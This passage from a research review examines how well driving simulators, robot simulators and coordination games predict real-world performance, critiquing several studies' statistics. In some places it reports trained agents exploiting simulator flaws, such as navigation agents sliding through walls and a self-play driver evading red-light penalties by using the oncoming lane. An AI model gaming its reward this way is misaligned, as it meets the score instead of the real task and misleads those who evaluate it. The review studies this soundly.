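| Fixed, 82° view | Relative | Relative | Relative |
| Fixed, three flat screens and no car body | Relative | Relative | Relative |

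The moving simulators came closer to the road on the two measures of vehicle control. Wandering was within about 10% of its level on the road, but 30% to 44% above that level in the fixed simulators. Klüver and colleagues plausibly suggest that someone looking down at a menu in a fixed simulator cannot tell where the car is going, while in a moving one they can still feel it drift. Motion made less difference to the time per task, which depends mostly on the menus, and these were the same everywhere.

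The distance to the car ahead varied more in every simulator than on the road, by about 50% in the moving simulators and roughly 100% in the fixed ones. One reason may be that other drivers on the autobahn could pull into the gap, which encouraged people to stay close. The researchers had programmed the simulated traffic never to do this, even in the most expensive simulator.

Klüver and colleagues judged validity by the size of the differences between simulator and road, which was sensible because, with so many participants, even some tiny differences were statistically significant. But their measure of size compares those differences with the variation between tasks, which took from roughly 15 to 45 seconds. In the three simulators credited with absolute validity for time, people took 10% to 14% longer per task than on the road. That gap is small by this measure, but it would have been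 much larger if all the tasks had taken about the same time. The researchers call these conclusions debatable.

Their estimates also show that a simulator can reproduce large differences between tasks but still misorder tasks that differ only slightly. On the road, entering an address made the car wander about a third more than choosing a destination from a menu, and the simulator with the 220° view also showed a large gap. But the simulator reversed the order of the two most distracting tasks, which differed by only about 2% on the road.

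Researchers can still answer some questions with cheap simulators. Jamson and Jamson (2010), in *The validity of a low cost simulator*, had 18 people drive with a games-console steering wheel and one screen, and also in a full car cab with wrap-around screens. Distracting tasks slowed people down in both, but in the cheaper simulator they spent more time close to the car in front and steered more erratically. The U.S. Department of Transportation compared four simulators with very different costs and found that the most realistic ones gave good estimates of average speed, for example at roundabouts. It still recommends matching the simulator to the design question, and developed a formula to convert simulator speeds into road speeds.

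### Telling good drivers from bad ones

Most of these studies compare conditions, such as driving with a map and driving with a navigation system. Choosing an AI agent is more like giving a driving test, because the aim is to find out which individual is better. Simulators have a weaker record at comparing individual drivers.

Groeger and Murphy compared 30 experienced drivers' scores in two simulators with an examiner's assessment of their driving on the road. Overall scores in the two simulators correlated at 0.63 with each other, but at only 0.05 and 0.11 with the number of errors on the road. The 11 drivers who made at least one dangerous error on the road did no worse in the simulators than the rest. With 30 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.11 is about −0.26 to 0.45, so the study rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one.

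The measures also differed. The simulators tested reactions to pedestrians and brake lights, for example, while the examiner noted problems such as poor mirror use. Groeger and Murphy conclude that the situations and measures have to match closely. But matching the measures may not be enough. In *Older adult driving performance assessed under simulated and on-road conditions*, Costello, Barco and colleagues used the same system to record the errors of 61 people aged 66 to 92 in a simulator and on the road, and still found only modest agreement.

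Results for people who have had a stroke are mixed. *Screening Fitness to Drive After Stroke Across Demographic Subgroups* (2025) describes a 1988 study of 38 people in which simulator and road verdicts had a kappa of 0.29 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). *Impact of left vs. right hemisphere stroke on driving* (2026) cites research in which a simulator predicted performance on the road with 91% accuracy. The value of that accuracy depends on how many people pass. If 85% pass, predicting that everyone will pass would be right 85% of the time.

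A simulator can also be harder for some people than for others. In Daimler's fixed simulators, older participants controlled the car worse than younger ones, and older women did worst, although age and gender made little difference on the road. An employer who chose drivers with such a simulator would reject some people for a weakness they don't have in a real car. A game could also penalize an AI agent unfairly, for example by requiring split-second timing that its real job doesn't need.

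### Taking back control from an automated car

The driving research closest to human–AI cooperation concerns cars that steer themselves but sometimes need the driver to take over. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, studied 26 people in a simulator and 12 others in a Tesla Model S on English motorways, with a safety driver beside them. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the car signalled either that the driver should resume control or that automation was available. There was no emergency, and the researchers told drivers to respond only when they felt it was safe.

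The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 on the road, so the simulator lacked absolute validity. Eriksson and colleagues think most of the gap comes from being on a real road, partly because people feel more at risk there. But simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen, while Tesla drivers could use a lever, the brake or the steering wheel. The Tesla drivers also had more experience with driver-assistance systems, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

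The researchers nevertheless claim strong evidence of relative validity, mainly because response times in the two settings correlated at 0.97. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because they matched the 12 Tesla drivers with 12 similar simulator drivers, sorted the times from each setting from fastest to slowest, and correlated the two lists. Lists sorted this way nearly always have a high correlation. Suppose five people take 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 seconds in a simulator, and the same people take 7, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2 seconds on the road. The slowest person in one setting is the fastest in the other, and the correlation is −0.81, but sorting both lists raises it to 0.99.

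The 0.97 does show that response times were distributed similarly on the road and in the simulator, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. That's useful to carmakers, who have to allow for slow drivers. The slowest response took about 15 seconds on the road and 26 in the simulator.

To test relative validity, researchers need to compare at least two conditions in both settings, such as a spoken request and a flashing light. The only such comparison here is between resuming control and handing it over. Resuming control took longer than handing it over in the simulator (medians of 4.56 and 4.20 seconds) but was slightly quicker on the road (3.08 and 3.18 seconds). The differences are small and the controls were not the same, but the medians don't support the claim of relative validity.

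The automation also differed between the settings. In the simulator, it switched off only when the driver pressed the button. On the road, Tesla's Autopilot could fail, such as where lane markings were missing, and the researchers told drivers to keep checking whether it was on. People may have responded faster on the road because they were watching a system that could fail. Tests of other AI systems can have the same problem if the system is more reliable in the test than in use, because people may then supervise it differently.

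A successful handover also depends on more than response time. Schwarz cites findings that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car, and up to 40 seconds to steady it completely. A simulator that predicted response times perfectly might still not show which warning leads to the safest driving.

### Validity for one measure and one question

Calling a simulator "valid" is too vague, because a simulator can reproduce some parts of driving and not others. Daimler's moving simulators reproduced wandering in the lane but not the distance to the car ahead, and the simulator near The Hague matched wrong turns better than speed. Researchers still sometimes describe a whole simulator as validated. *Lane departure on combined curves* (2026) does so because at least 75% of people in earlier tests didn't feel sick, stopped within 2 metres of a line and judged the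 size of traffic signs accurately. None of these tests measured how well people keep to their lane on a curve, which was the subject of the study. Lane keeping can be much worse in a simulator than on the road. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times on the road.

In principle, researchers should validate every simulator for every task, but Knapper and colleagues note that this would remove most of the reasons for using one. In practice, researchers have to judge whether a new question is close enough to one already tested. Likewise, if they showed that Overcooked ranks agents correctly for warehouse work, they would still have little evidence about whether it does so for driving or medical advice.

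Unlike a driving simulator, Overcooked does not copy a particular task, and no real workplace corresponds to its Counter Circuit layout. Researchers can use the same route in a simulator and on the road and measure speed in km/h in both, but before they can validate a coordination game, they have to decide which job it should predict and what counts as success in that job. Two teams could reasonably make different choices.

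The participants also differ. People bring years of driving habits into a simulator, and the same person can drive in both settings. An agent trained only to play Overcooked can't do housework, so researchers usually can't test the same agent in both the game and a home. They can compare training methods, or general-purpose models that can do both tasks, but that adds a step to the inference.

The simulated shop in τ-bench is much more like a driving simulator, because it copies an existing job. A retailer could check it against real customers, much as Knapper and colleagues checked their simulator against the road.

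## Robot simulators compared with real robots

Roboticists can often run the same control programs in a simulator and on a real robot, and compare how the programs rank in each. Several groups have done this, though mostly with robots that work alone.

### Where the gap comes from

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the setting it imitates. It arises partly because simulators only approximate friction, weight and the response of motors. Images from real cameras also have noise and uneven lighting, and a program that has only seen clean, computer-generated images may misread them.

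In *i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues, 2022), a robot arm learned in simulation to play table tennis with people. It failed completely on the real table unless the simulator had included the short delay before sensors register an event.

The last source is training, because an agent that learns by trial and error will use anything that raises its score, including errors in the simulator.

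### Nine agents in one room

In 2019, researchers held a contest in a simulator called Habitat, in which navigation agents had to reach a point given by its distance and direction. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether the agents would rank in the same order on a real robot.

1. They trained nine agents in simulation, varying the camera input and the training settings.
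2. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres in three ways, and scanned each arrangement to make a simulated copy.
3. They ran every agent three times on five routes through each arrangement, both in the copy and on a small wheeled robot. This made 810 runs.
4. They correlated the agents' simulated scores with their real ones.

They measured the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal. They also used SPL, which takes efficiency into account. Under SPL, a failed run scores zero, and a successful run scores the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled.

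With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.603 for SPL and 0.18 for success. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, so their success rates there barely differed, although they differed widely on the robot.

Kadian and colleagues found that agents exploited how the Habitat simulator handled collisions. An agent that drove into a wall slid along it, and the simulator counted the slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through the wall. Agents learned to take shortcuts this way, but the real robot stopped when it hit something.

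The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination matched the contest's settings except that sliding was off.

| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

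The original simulator ranked the best agent first, but only narrowly. Three agents had SPL scores of 0.80 or 0.81 in simulation, but scored 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58 on the robot. With sliding turned off in the simulator, the best agent led by 0.06.

The study shows that researchers can measure how well a simulator predicts and then improve it. The improved figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best for these nine agents in this room and didn't test those settings on new agents or in other places. With nine agents, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.844 is also wide, about 0.41 to 0.97. But the researchers had a physical reason to expect that removing sliding would help, so the improvement is less likely to be luck.

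More realism did not always improve the predictions. Real robots never move exactly as commanded, yet the simulator's predictions were best when the simulated robot moved without random error. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of these errors was wrong.

Researchers could tune a coordination game in the same way, for example by changing how much each cook can see. They would first need to measure several agents in the real task.

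### How badly a simulator misorders robots

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for robot arms (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024). They tested policies (control programs) that had learned from recordings of real robots.

A rank correlation treats all swaps of neighbouring policies alike, even if one swap matters much more than another. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the real success rates of policies i and j,

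violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

The MMRV is the average, over all policies, of each policy's largest violation. Zero is best. This example uses invented numbers:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 45% | 30% |

Simulator 1 swaps the ranks of B and C, whose real success rates differ by 0.05. The largest violations are 0 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.05 for C, so the MMRV is 0.10/3, or about 0.03. Simulator 2 swaps A and B, which differ by 0.30, so its MMRV is 0.60/3 = 0.20. Both simulators have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the real robot, but someone who relied on Simulator 2 would choose a policy that succeeds 30 percentage points less often than the best one.

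A low MMRV can also mean that the policies hardly differ in performance. In the earlier invented example, the five agents' game and deployment rankings had a correlation of −0.8, but the MMRV was only 0.05 because no two agents differed by more than 6 points in deployment.

Li and colleagues worked to make the simulated arm's movements and the scene's appearance match the real ones. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm followed the real arm's path. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

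The study compared six policies on three kinds of task: picking up a drink can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The average MMRV was 0.056 and the average correlation was 0.924. These results somewhat overstate how well the simulator predicts real performance, because three of the six policies were versions of one program saved at different stages of training, including the very beginning, and almost any test would rank a barely trained policy near the bottom.

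A separate experiment is more convincing because the prediction came before the test on the real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was much more sensitive to the appearance of the robot's arm than another policy, RT-1-X. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive.

As with Habitat, partial realism could make the predictions worse. In the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual corrections and 0.050 with all of them. It rose to 0.142 when the background and drawer were realistic but the arm was uncorrected. Li and colleagues suggest that policies perform badly in scenes whose parts don't match.

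Scores from later simulators have correlated well with real-robot results on simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated scores with results from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on tests with real robots. For picking up objects, the rank correlation was 0.98. For opening and closing things, the correlations were positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

### Tests inside generated video

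Building a simulated kitchen or workshop by hand takes a lot of work. Many groups now use a world model instead, which is a program that learns from recordings to predict what a robot's camera will see after each action. The test starts from a real photograph. The policy, which is the program that controls the robot, chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that image. A person or another AI model then watches the video and judges whether the robot completed the task.

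*RoboWorld* (2026) reports that eight policies ranked in nearly the same order in its world model as on RoboArena, and that the correlation improved with more trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. Even with so few policies, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.85 to nearly 1. However, this was an easier test than the one in *RoboWorld*, because the world model received each policy's full action sequence in advance and the policies didn't have to react to generated images.

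World models tend to overestimate how well robot policies perform. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), three policies got further with their tasks in generated video than on the real robot, though the better of two world models preserved their ranking fairly well. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes one reason for the overestimates, which is that a model may generate a video of the task succeeding even after the robot fails to grasp an object. Extra training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

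A simulator that predicts a robot's failures well on one task may not do so on another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) used six world models to evaluate a humanoid robot that swept up trash and collected clothes. Which world model best predicted how the robot failed depended on the task and on the aspect of failure measured.

Some high correlations also come from combining tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task because rankings of only four methods per task are unstable. The pooled correlation is steadier, but it partly measures whether the simulator reproduces the difference between easy and hard tasks. Suppose methods A and B succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task and 20% and 10% on a hard one. A simulator that gives 80% and 90% on the easy task and 10% and 20% on the hard one ranks the methods wrongly on both tasks, yet the pooled correlation is 0.96.

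Simulated tests can rank robots very well on some tasks when the robot works alone. Testing a robot that works with a person also requires simulating the person, which is harder to do accurately than simulating an object such as a drawer.

### Robots that work with people

Some research on "human-robot collaboration" involves no physical robot. In *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) and *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the test is Overcooked-AI on a screen. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) criticizes research on training with varied partners for staying in simulated games and often not testing with real people.

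Moving to physical robots changes the coordination problem. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) notes that its robots acted simultaneously in each time step in simulation but not in the real world. Overcooked players, like the simulated robots, act in shared time steps, so the game can't show whether an agent copes with a partner who is halfway through a movement.

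Abeyruwan and colleagues made one of the most thorough attempts to bring a simulated partner closer to a real one. In their table tennis project, a robot and a person tried to keep a rally going as long as possible. To simulate the person, the researchers needed to know how people hit the ball to the robot, but people couldn't rally with a robot that hadn't learned to play. They started with a crude model based on people hitting balls across the table with no robot playing. Its 16 numbers set the range of ball positions, speeds and landing points. They trained the robot with this model, had it play with a real person, updated the model from that person's shots and repeated the process.

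Five amateur players each trained a robot this way. Four of them had rallies 70% to 175% longer than with a robot that had as much real practice but whose simulated player was never updated. The average over all rallies improved by only about 9%, because it was dominated by the better players' long rallies. A comparison of two robots can therefore depend heavily on who plays with them.

Other projects have trained humanoid robots to carry objects. *COACT* (2026) trained a robot only with a simulated partner and reports a success rate of 83.9% in simulation and 76.7% over 120 trials with three people. The drop is small, but the people followed the movements that the robot expected, which removes much of the difficulty of working with a new partner. *Cognition to Control* (2026) compared a new method with an older one on carrying tasks with a person. Both methods succeeded in every trial of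 one task. On two others, the new method succeeded in all five trials and in four of five, while the older method succeeded in two of five on each. With so few trials, luck could explain much of the difference.

In *GenPHRI* (2026), a robot that had learned in simulation to scratch a person's arm reached 79% of its targets on average when the arm stayed still, but 63% when the arm moved in a way that training had not covered.

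These studies show that skills learned with simulated partners can work with real people. But most tested one method or compared methods only on the real robot, so they don't show whether simulated tests rank coordination methods correctly. No one seems to have ranked several methods in Overcooked or a similar game and then ranked the same methods on physical robots. Even on screen, it is still unclear whether rankings from cross-play hold up with human players, and *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) plans a study to find out.

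### Drivers that learned from copies of themselves

Driving also requires coordination with strangers, and self-play has produced strong simulated drivers. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained an agent over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of human driving. Copies of the agent controlled all the traffic, with random differences in vehicle size and in how heavily each driver's reward weighted comfort, collisions and red lights.

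The researchers then tested it on three benchmarks it had not trained on, and it outscored the best agents designed for each. In CARLA, hand-written rules control the other cars. nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic, but in these tests the other cars mostly followed a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

In a separate test, the agent drove over 3 million kilometres between incidents on average. Americans drive about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but the two figures aren't comparable because the agent shared the simulated road with copies of itself, all set to drive safely. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and can't yet make claims about real roads.

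*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the other drivers matter by changing the program that controlled the other cars in 1,000 highly interactive traffic situations. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Driver | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Recorded human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of rules and self-play | 74 | 57 | 52 |
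| Self-play | 59 | 45 | 37 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 34 | 28 | 38 |
| Rules that compare several plans | 29 | 24 | 21 |
| Rules for following the car ahead | 21 | 15 | 12 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play drivers adapt too closely to the traffic they trained with. The self-play driver lost 22 points when recorded human drivers replaced self-play traffic, and its 25-point lead over the imitator disappeared. The scores carried over badly, but only those two drivers changed places, so the order held fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between the two columns. The imitator also had an advantage with human traffic, because it had learned from recordings in the same collection.

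They also found that a simple program that follows its lane and checks for collisions does very well on nuPlan's standard test. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence of coordination, as it is in Overcooked kitchens where one good cook can score alone. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a driving program trained by self-play beat the leading specialized programs on the same test.

A little human data can make self-play drivers more compatible with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a self-play driver caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes with recorded human traffic. The rate fell to 0.7% with a penalty for departing from habits learned from 30 minutes of human driving. But recorded cars can't respond to the driver by braking or giving way, so this test doesn't measure the mutual adjustment needed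 for coordination on a real road.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen want to put a driving agent trained by self-play on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, but so far they have tested it only in simulation (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026). It scored about 30 out of 100 on a set of CARLA routes on which the Gigaflow agent scored 93. Like the agents that slid along walls, it had learned to exploit an error in its training simulator. It got around some red lights by driving in the oncoming lane, because the simulator penalized only cars that crossed the stop line in their own lane.

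### Varying the physics and varying the partner

To reduce the sim-to-real gap, roboticists often change the simulator's physics at random during training, which they call domain randomization. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest average score,

E[J(π, ξ)],

where ξ stands for settings such as friction or weight, drawn at random for each practice run, and J is the score. A policy that works over the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot if the real values lie inside it. The policy also has to respond to what it observes, because it can't rely on one memorized set of movements.

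Sisask and colleagues varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration by up to 10% either way, without giving the agent this information. Without this variation, the agent steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no real progress.

Replacing ξ with a randomly chosen partner gives the usual method for training cooperative agents. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for assistive robots, draws the same parallel, and *When Will You Hand It Over?* (Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues, 2026) tests it in a task that involves both physics and coordination. A simulated humanoid robot learned to take a parcel from a simulated hand as the two trained together by self-play. The table shows the percentage of successful handovers in two training runs.

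| Partner | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training partner | 95 | 90 |
| The training partner from the other run | 96 | 80 |
| Unfamiliar hand-written partners | 31 | 31 |

When Khoshnazar and colleagues delayed the robot's own partner by one second and changed nothing else, success fell from 95% to 6% in the first training run and from 87% to 34% in the second. Training with saved earlier versions of the partner hadn't prevented the drop, because those versions had the same timing. Cross-play between the two runs had made the robot seem to work well with strangers, because both training partners had learned to offer the parcel immediately.

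The researchers then gave the partner a random delay of up to one second in each practice handover. Success with the unfamiliar partners rose to about 80% in both runs, compared with 35% and 41% after the same amount of extra practice without delays. Varying partners worked, as varying physics does, once the researchers had found what to vary. The unfamiliar partners were still programs, so the result doesn't show how the robot would do with people.

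The parallel is weaker when partners follow conflicting conventions. A robot can often handle both slippery and rough boxes by gripping a little harder, but no compromise works with both a partner who swerves left and one who swerves right. The robot has to find out which kind of partner it has, and the partner, unlike friction, may be adjusting at the same time to what the robot seems to be planning.

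It is also harder to know which variations to include. Engineers can list the main physical properties of a box and measure a plausible range for each, but they have no such list for people. In *Assistax*, robots that trained with five similar partners did much worse with 625 new ones, almost entirely because the new partners had different preferences. The gap shrank a lot when the robots trained with more partners or more representative ones. In the handover study, one type of partner permanently pulled the parcel away if it moved more than 3 centimetres before they let go. Even after training with random delays and several styles of letting go, the robot succeeded with that partner less than 5% of the time.

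## Studies that compare game results with real work

The most direct test of whether a coordination game predicts performance in deployment is to score the same AI agents both in the game and while people use them for real work. Several studies include part of this design. The closest one compares 41 AI models in games and in a work-like task, but no people took part. Workplace trials involve people, but they usually test one AI system and don't include a game.

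### Six games and a scientific report

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) looked for a quick way to screen language models for teamwork. They had 41 models play six games from economics, then analyse data and write reports. Playing all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, while a single report took 10.4 minutes.

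In each game, ten copies of a model normally played in two groups of five.

| Game | What each player does | Most cooperative choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Chooses an effort from 0 to 10; the lowest choice limits everyone's payoff | 10 |
| Common pool | Takes 0 to 10 tokens from a pool of 100; the rest triples and all ten share it | 0 |
| Common pool with fines | Does the same, then can pay to fine members of their own group | Take 0 |
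| Collective risk | Gives 0 to 10 tokens in each of ten rounds; if the total is below 100, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses their savings | 1 per round |
| O-Ring | Takes 0 to 10 units from a shared pool to do one part of a job; one bad part ruins the group's product | 6 |
| Public goods | Keeps ten tokens or puts them in a fund for the group or a fund for everyone | Give to the group |

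The O-Ring game needs some explanation. If every player takes w units, each group produces

1000 × (200 − 10w)/200 × (w/10)⁵,

and everyone gets a reward of 20, minus the units they took, if both groups produce at least 50. When all the players take 5 units, each group produces 23 and the project fails. When they all take 6, each group produces 54 and it succeeds. Taking 10 also succeeds, but costs each player 4 more units for the same reward.

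For the reports, Kumar and colleagues generated four artificial datasets, on animal populations, industrial sensors, medical biomarkers and the location of natural resources. Four teams worked in sequence to prepare the data, build a statistical model, evaluate it and write the report. Each team had two or three copies of the same language model in different roles. All four teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, so a wasteful team could leave too little for the others.

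Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then rated each report on accuracy (whether it found the patterns the researchers had built into the data), quality (how sound the methods were), and completeness (how many of seven required sections had real content). The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, from 17,388 runs.

The table shows how much each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a game measure rises by one standard deviation. The 95% intervals are in parentheses.

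| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) | −0.039 (−0.065 to −0.013) | −0.096 (−0.146 to −0.045) |
| Common pool: amount taken | −0.065 (−0.082 to −0.047) | 0.651 (0.597 to 0.705) | 0.043 (−0.041 to 0.130) |
| Common pool with fines: amount taken | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) | −0.520 (−0.578 to −0.464) | 0.311 (0.199 to 0.419) |
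| Collective risk: contribution | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) | 0.013 (0.010 to 0.015) | −0.023 (−0.027 to −0.019) |
| O-Ring: amount taken | −0.023 (−0.028 to −0.017) | −0.162 (−0.176 to −0.148) | −0.232 (−0.254 to −0.210) |
| Public goods: contribution to the group | −0.052 (−0.070 to −0.034) | 0.151 (0.108 to 0.194) | −0.268 (−0.342 to −0.195) |

These estimates control for general ability, using the model's size, whether it reasons at length before answering, and its scores on tests of following instructions, broad knowledge and mathematics. They also control for the task, the budget and the size of the teams. All but one of the 18 intervals exclude zero, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to cooperate is a measurable property that general ability doesn't fully explain.

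### How far those games predict the reports

Models that cooperated more in the games did not consistently write better reports, so the results don't consistently support the idea that cooperation in games leads to better teamwork. In four of the games (weakest link, the two common pools and public goods), it is clear which way of playing is more cooperative. Across these games, more cooperative play went with better reports in four of the 12 results and with worse reports in seven, and one was unclear. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but those reports were less complete and of lower quality.

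The O-Ring measure is the only one strongly related to all three ratings in the same direction, but it is hard to interpret. According to the paper's abstract, models do better if they "invest in multiplicative team production". In this game, though, players invest by taking units from the pool, and models that took more wrote worse reports. Taking more is cooperative up to 6 units and wasteful above that, so a single straight-line estimate can't show whether cooperation helped.

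Kumar and colleagues report that several small models chose numbers close to 10 in the weakest-link, common-pool and collective-risk games, so these models may not have been cooperating or competing. A model that always picks the highest number looks perfectly cooperative in the weakest-link game and perfectly greedy in the common-pool game. Its scores are better evidence of whether it understood the rules than of how it treats its partners.

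The two largest estimates, 0.651 and −0.520, are also suspiciously large. Quality is scored from 0 to 1, so they would mean that a fairly ordinary difference in one game turns a bad report into a good one. The estimates are probably this large because models behave similarly in the two versions of the common pool, which makes it hard to separate their effects. A model one standard deviation above average in both versions would have a predicted quality only 0.13 higher. As a check, Kumar and colleagues estimated the game measures separately from the reports, and the two figures shrank to 0.418 and −0.261.

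The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. A model's game measures are the same for all its reports, so there are really only 41 models to compare, from 12 families, and the analysis uses 11 characteristics to tell them apart. It has no term for other reasons why one model's reports might be better than another's. If such reasons account for a share ρ of the unexplained variation, and each model has m results, the intervals should be wider by a factor of roughly

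√[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here m averages about 85. If ρ were only 0.1, the intervals should be about three times as wide. The interval for weakest-link effort and accuracy would then run from −0.015 to 0.053, which includes zero. The intervals for the O-Ring results would still exclude zero.

"Predict" is also a strong word for this analysis, which fits one equation to all 41 models at once. A better test would leave out one family of models at a time and forecast its results from the others, as Gevers and Daelemans did with commonsense quizzes. Kumar and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "predictive association" when describing their method.

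Even a successful forecast would be little evidence about how people work with AI, because each team consisted of copies of one model, both in the games and in the report task. The study can't show how a model would work with a person, or even with a different model. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the researchers left out the leading commercial models so that the judges would never rate their own work. The ratings are also fairly rough. On a sample of 50 reports, the judge's accuracy scores differed from those of human experts by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale.

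The study is still a useful template because it tests the same agents in games and in a longer task that somebody might want done. To test how the agents perform in deployment, researchers would have to add people who need the reports.

### When a stand-in task reversed people's preferences

Including people in a study isn't enough if they do an artificial task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), a well-known early example, compared two ways for an AI to explain its advice. The AI predicted from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One version showed four similar meals as its explanation, and the other listed the main ingredients it had detected. Both versions were correct 75% of the time.

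At the time, researchers often tested AI explanations with a proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will decide. Buçinca and colleagues gave this task to 183 people. In a second experiment, 102 people made their own judgments about meals with the AI's advice, which is what such a system is for. Of these, 65 saw the explanations.

| Result | Predicting the AI | Judging the meals |
|---|---|---|
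| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted that AI more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Preference and trust both reversed between the proxy task and the real task. The proxy task results also did not indicate that showing similar meals would help people notice the AI's mistakes. In the real task, people preferred the version that made the AI's mistakes harder to notice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

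The researchers suspect that attention explains the reversal. People who have to predict an AI's decision must study its explanation, while people judging a meal can accept the advice without doing so. An interview study supports this, but only weakly, because it had just 11 participants. They judged the meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals, as most people did in the proxy task.

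The same problem could affect Overcooked. Players have to watch their partner constantly to avoid collisions, but a programmer can leave a coding agent alone for an hour and then approve its work without reading it. An agent that is easy to work with when watched closely may not be the best one to leave unsupervised.

This single reversal between two versions of an AI can't show how often artificial tasks mislead, and people's overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either task. But the two tasks were much more alike than Overcooked and office work are. Both experiments were short online studies that used the same photographs and nearly the same explanations.

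Greater realism can change behaviour in a coordination game too. *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played in pairs, using either virtual cars or real robotic ones, with or without AI help in steering. It found that realism encouraged people to return each other's favours, but that they played more selfishly with AI assistance. A study that used only virtual cars could not have found that the benefit of realism depended on whether AI was involved.

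### Replacing a teammate with an AI

An experiment with a Nintendo game gives a prediction that we can compare with later studies of work. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) used a minigame in which teams rush to collect ingredients for a recipe, much as in Overcooked. According to an interview with Kogut in Harvard Business Review (*When AI Teammates Come On Board*, 2024), the study had 110 two-person teams. Everyone first played four rounds alone. The teams then played 12 one-minute rounds, with two teams at a time sharing a screen. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in AI.

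Playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people did better. But in the first round after an AI replaced one member, teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people on teams with an AI were worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into teammates more. Performance fell most in low- and medium-skilled teams and did not fall in highly skilled ones.

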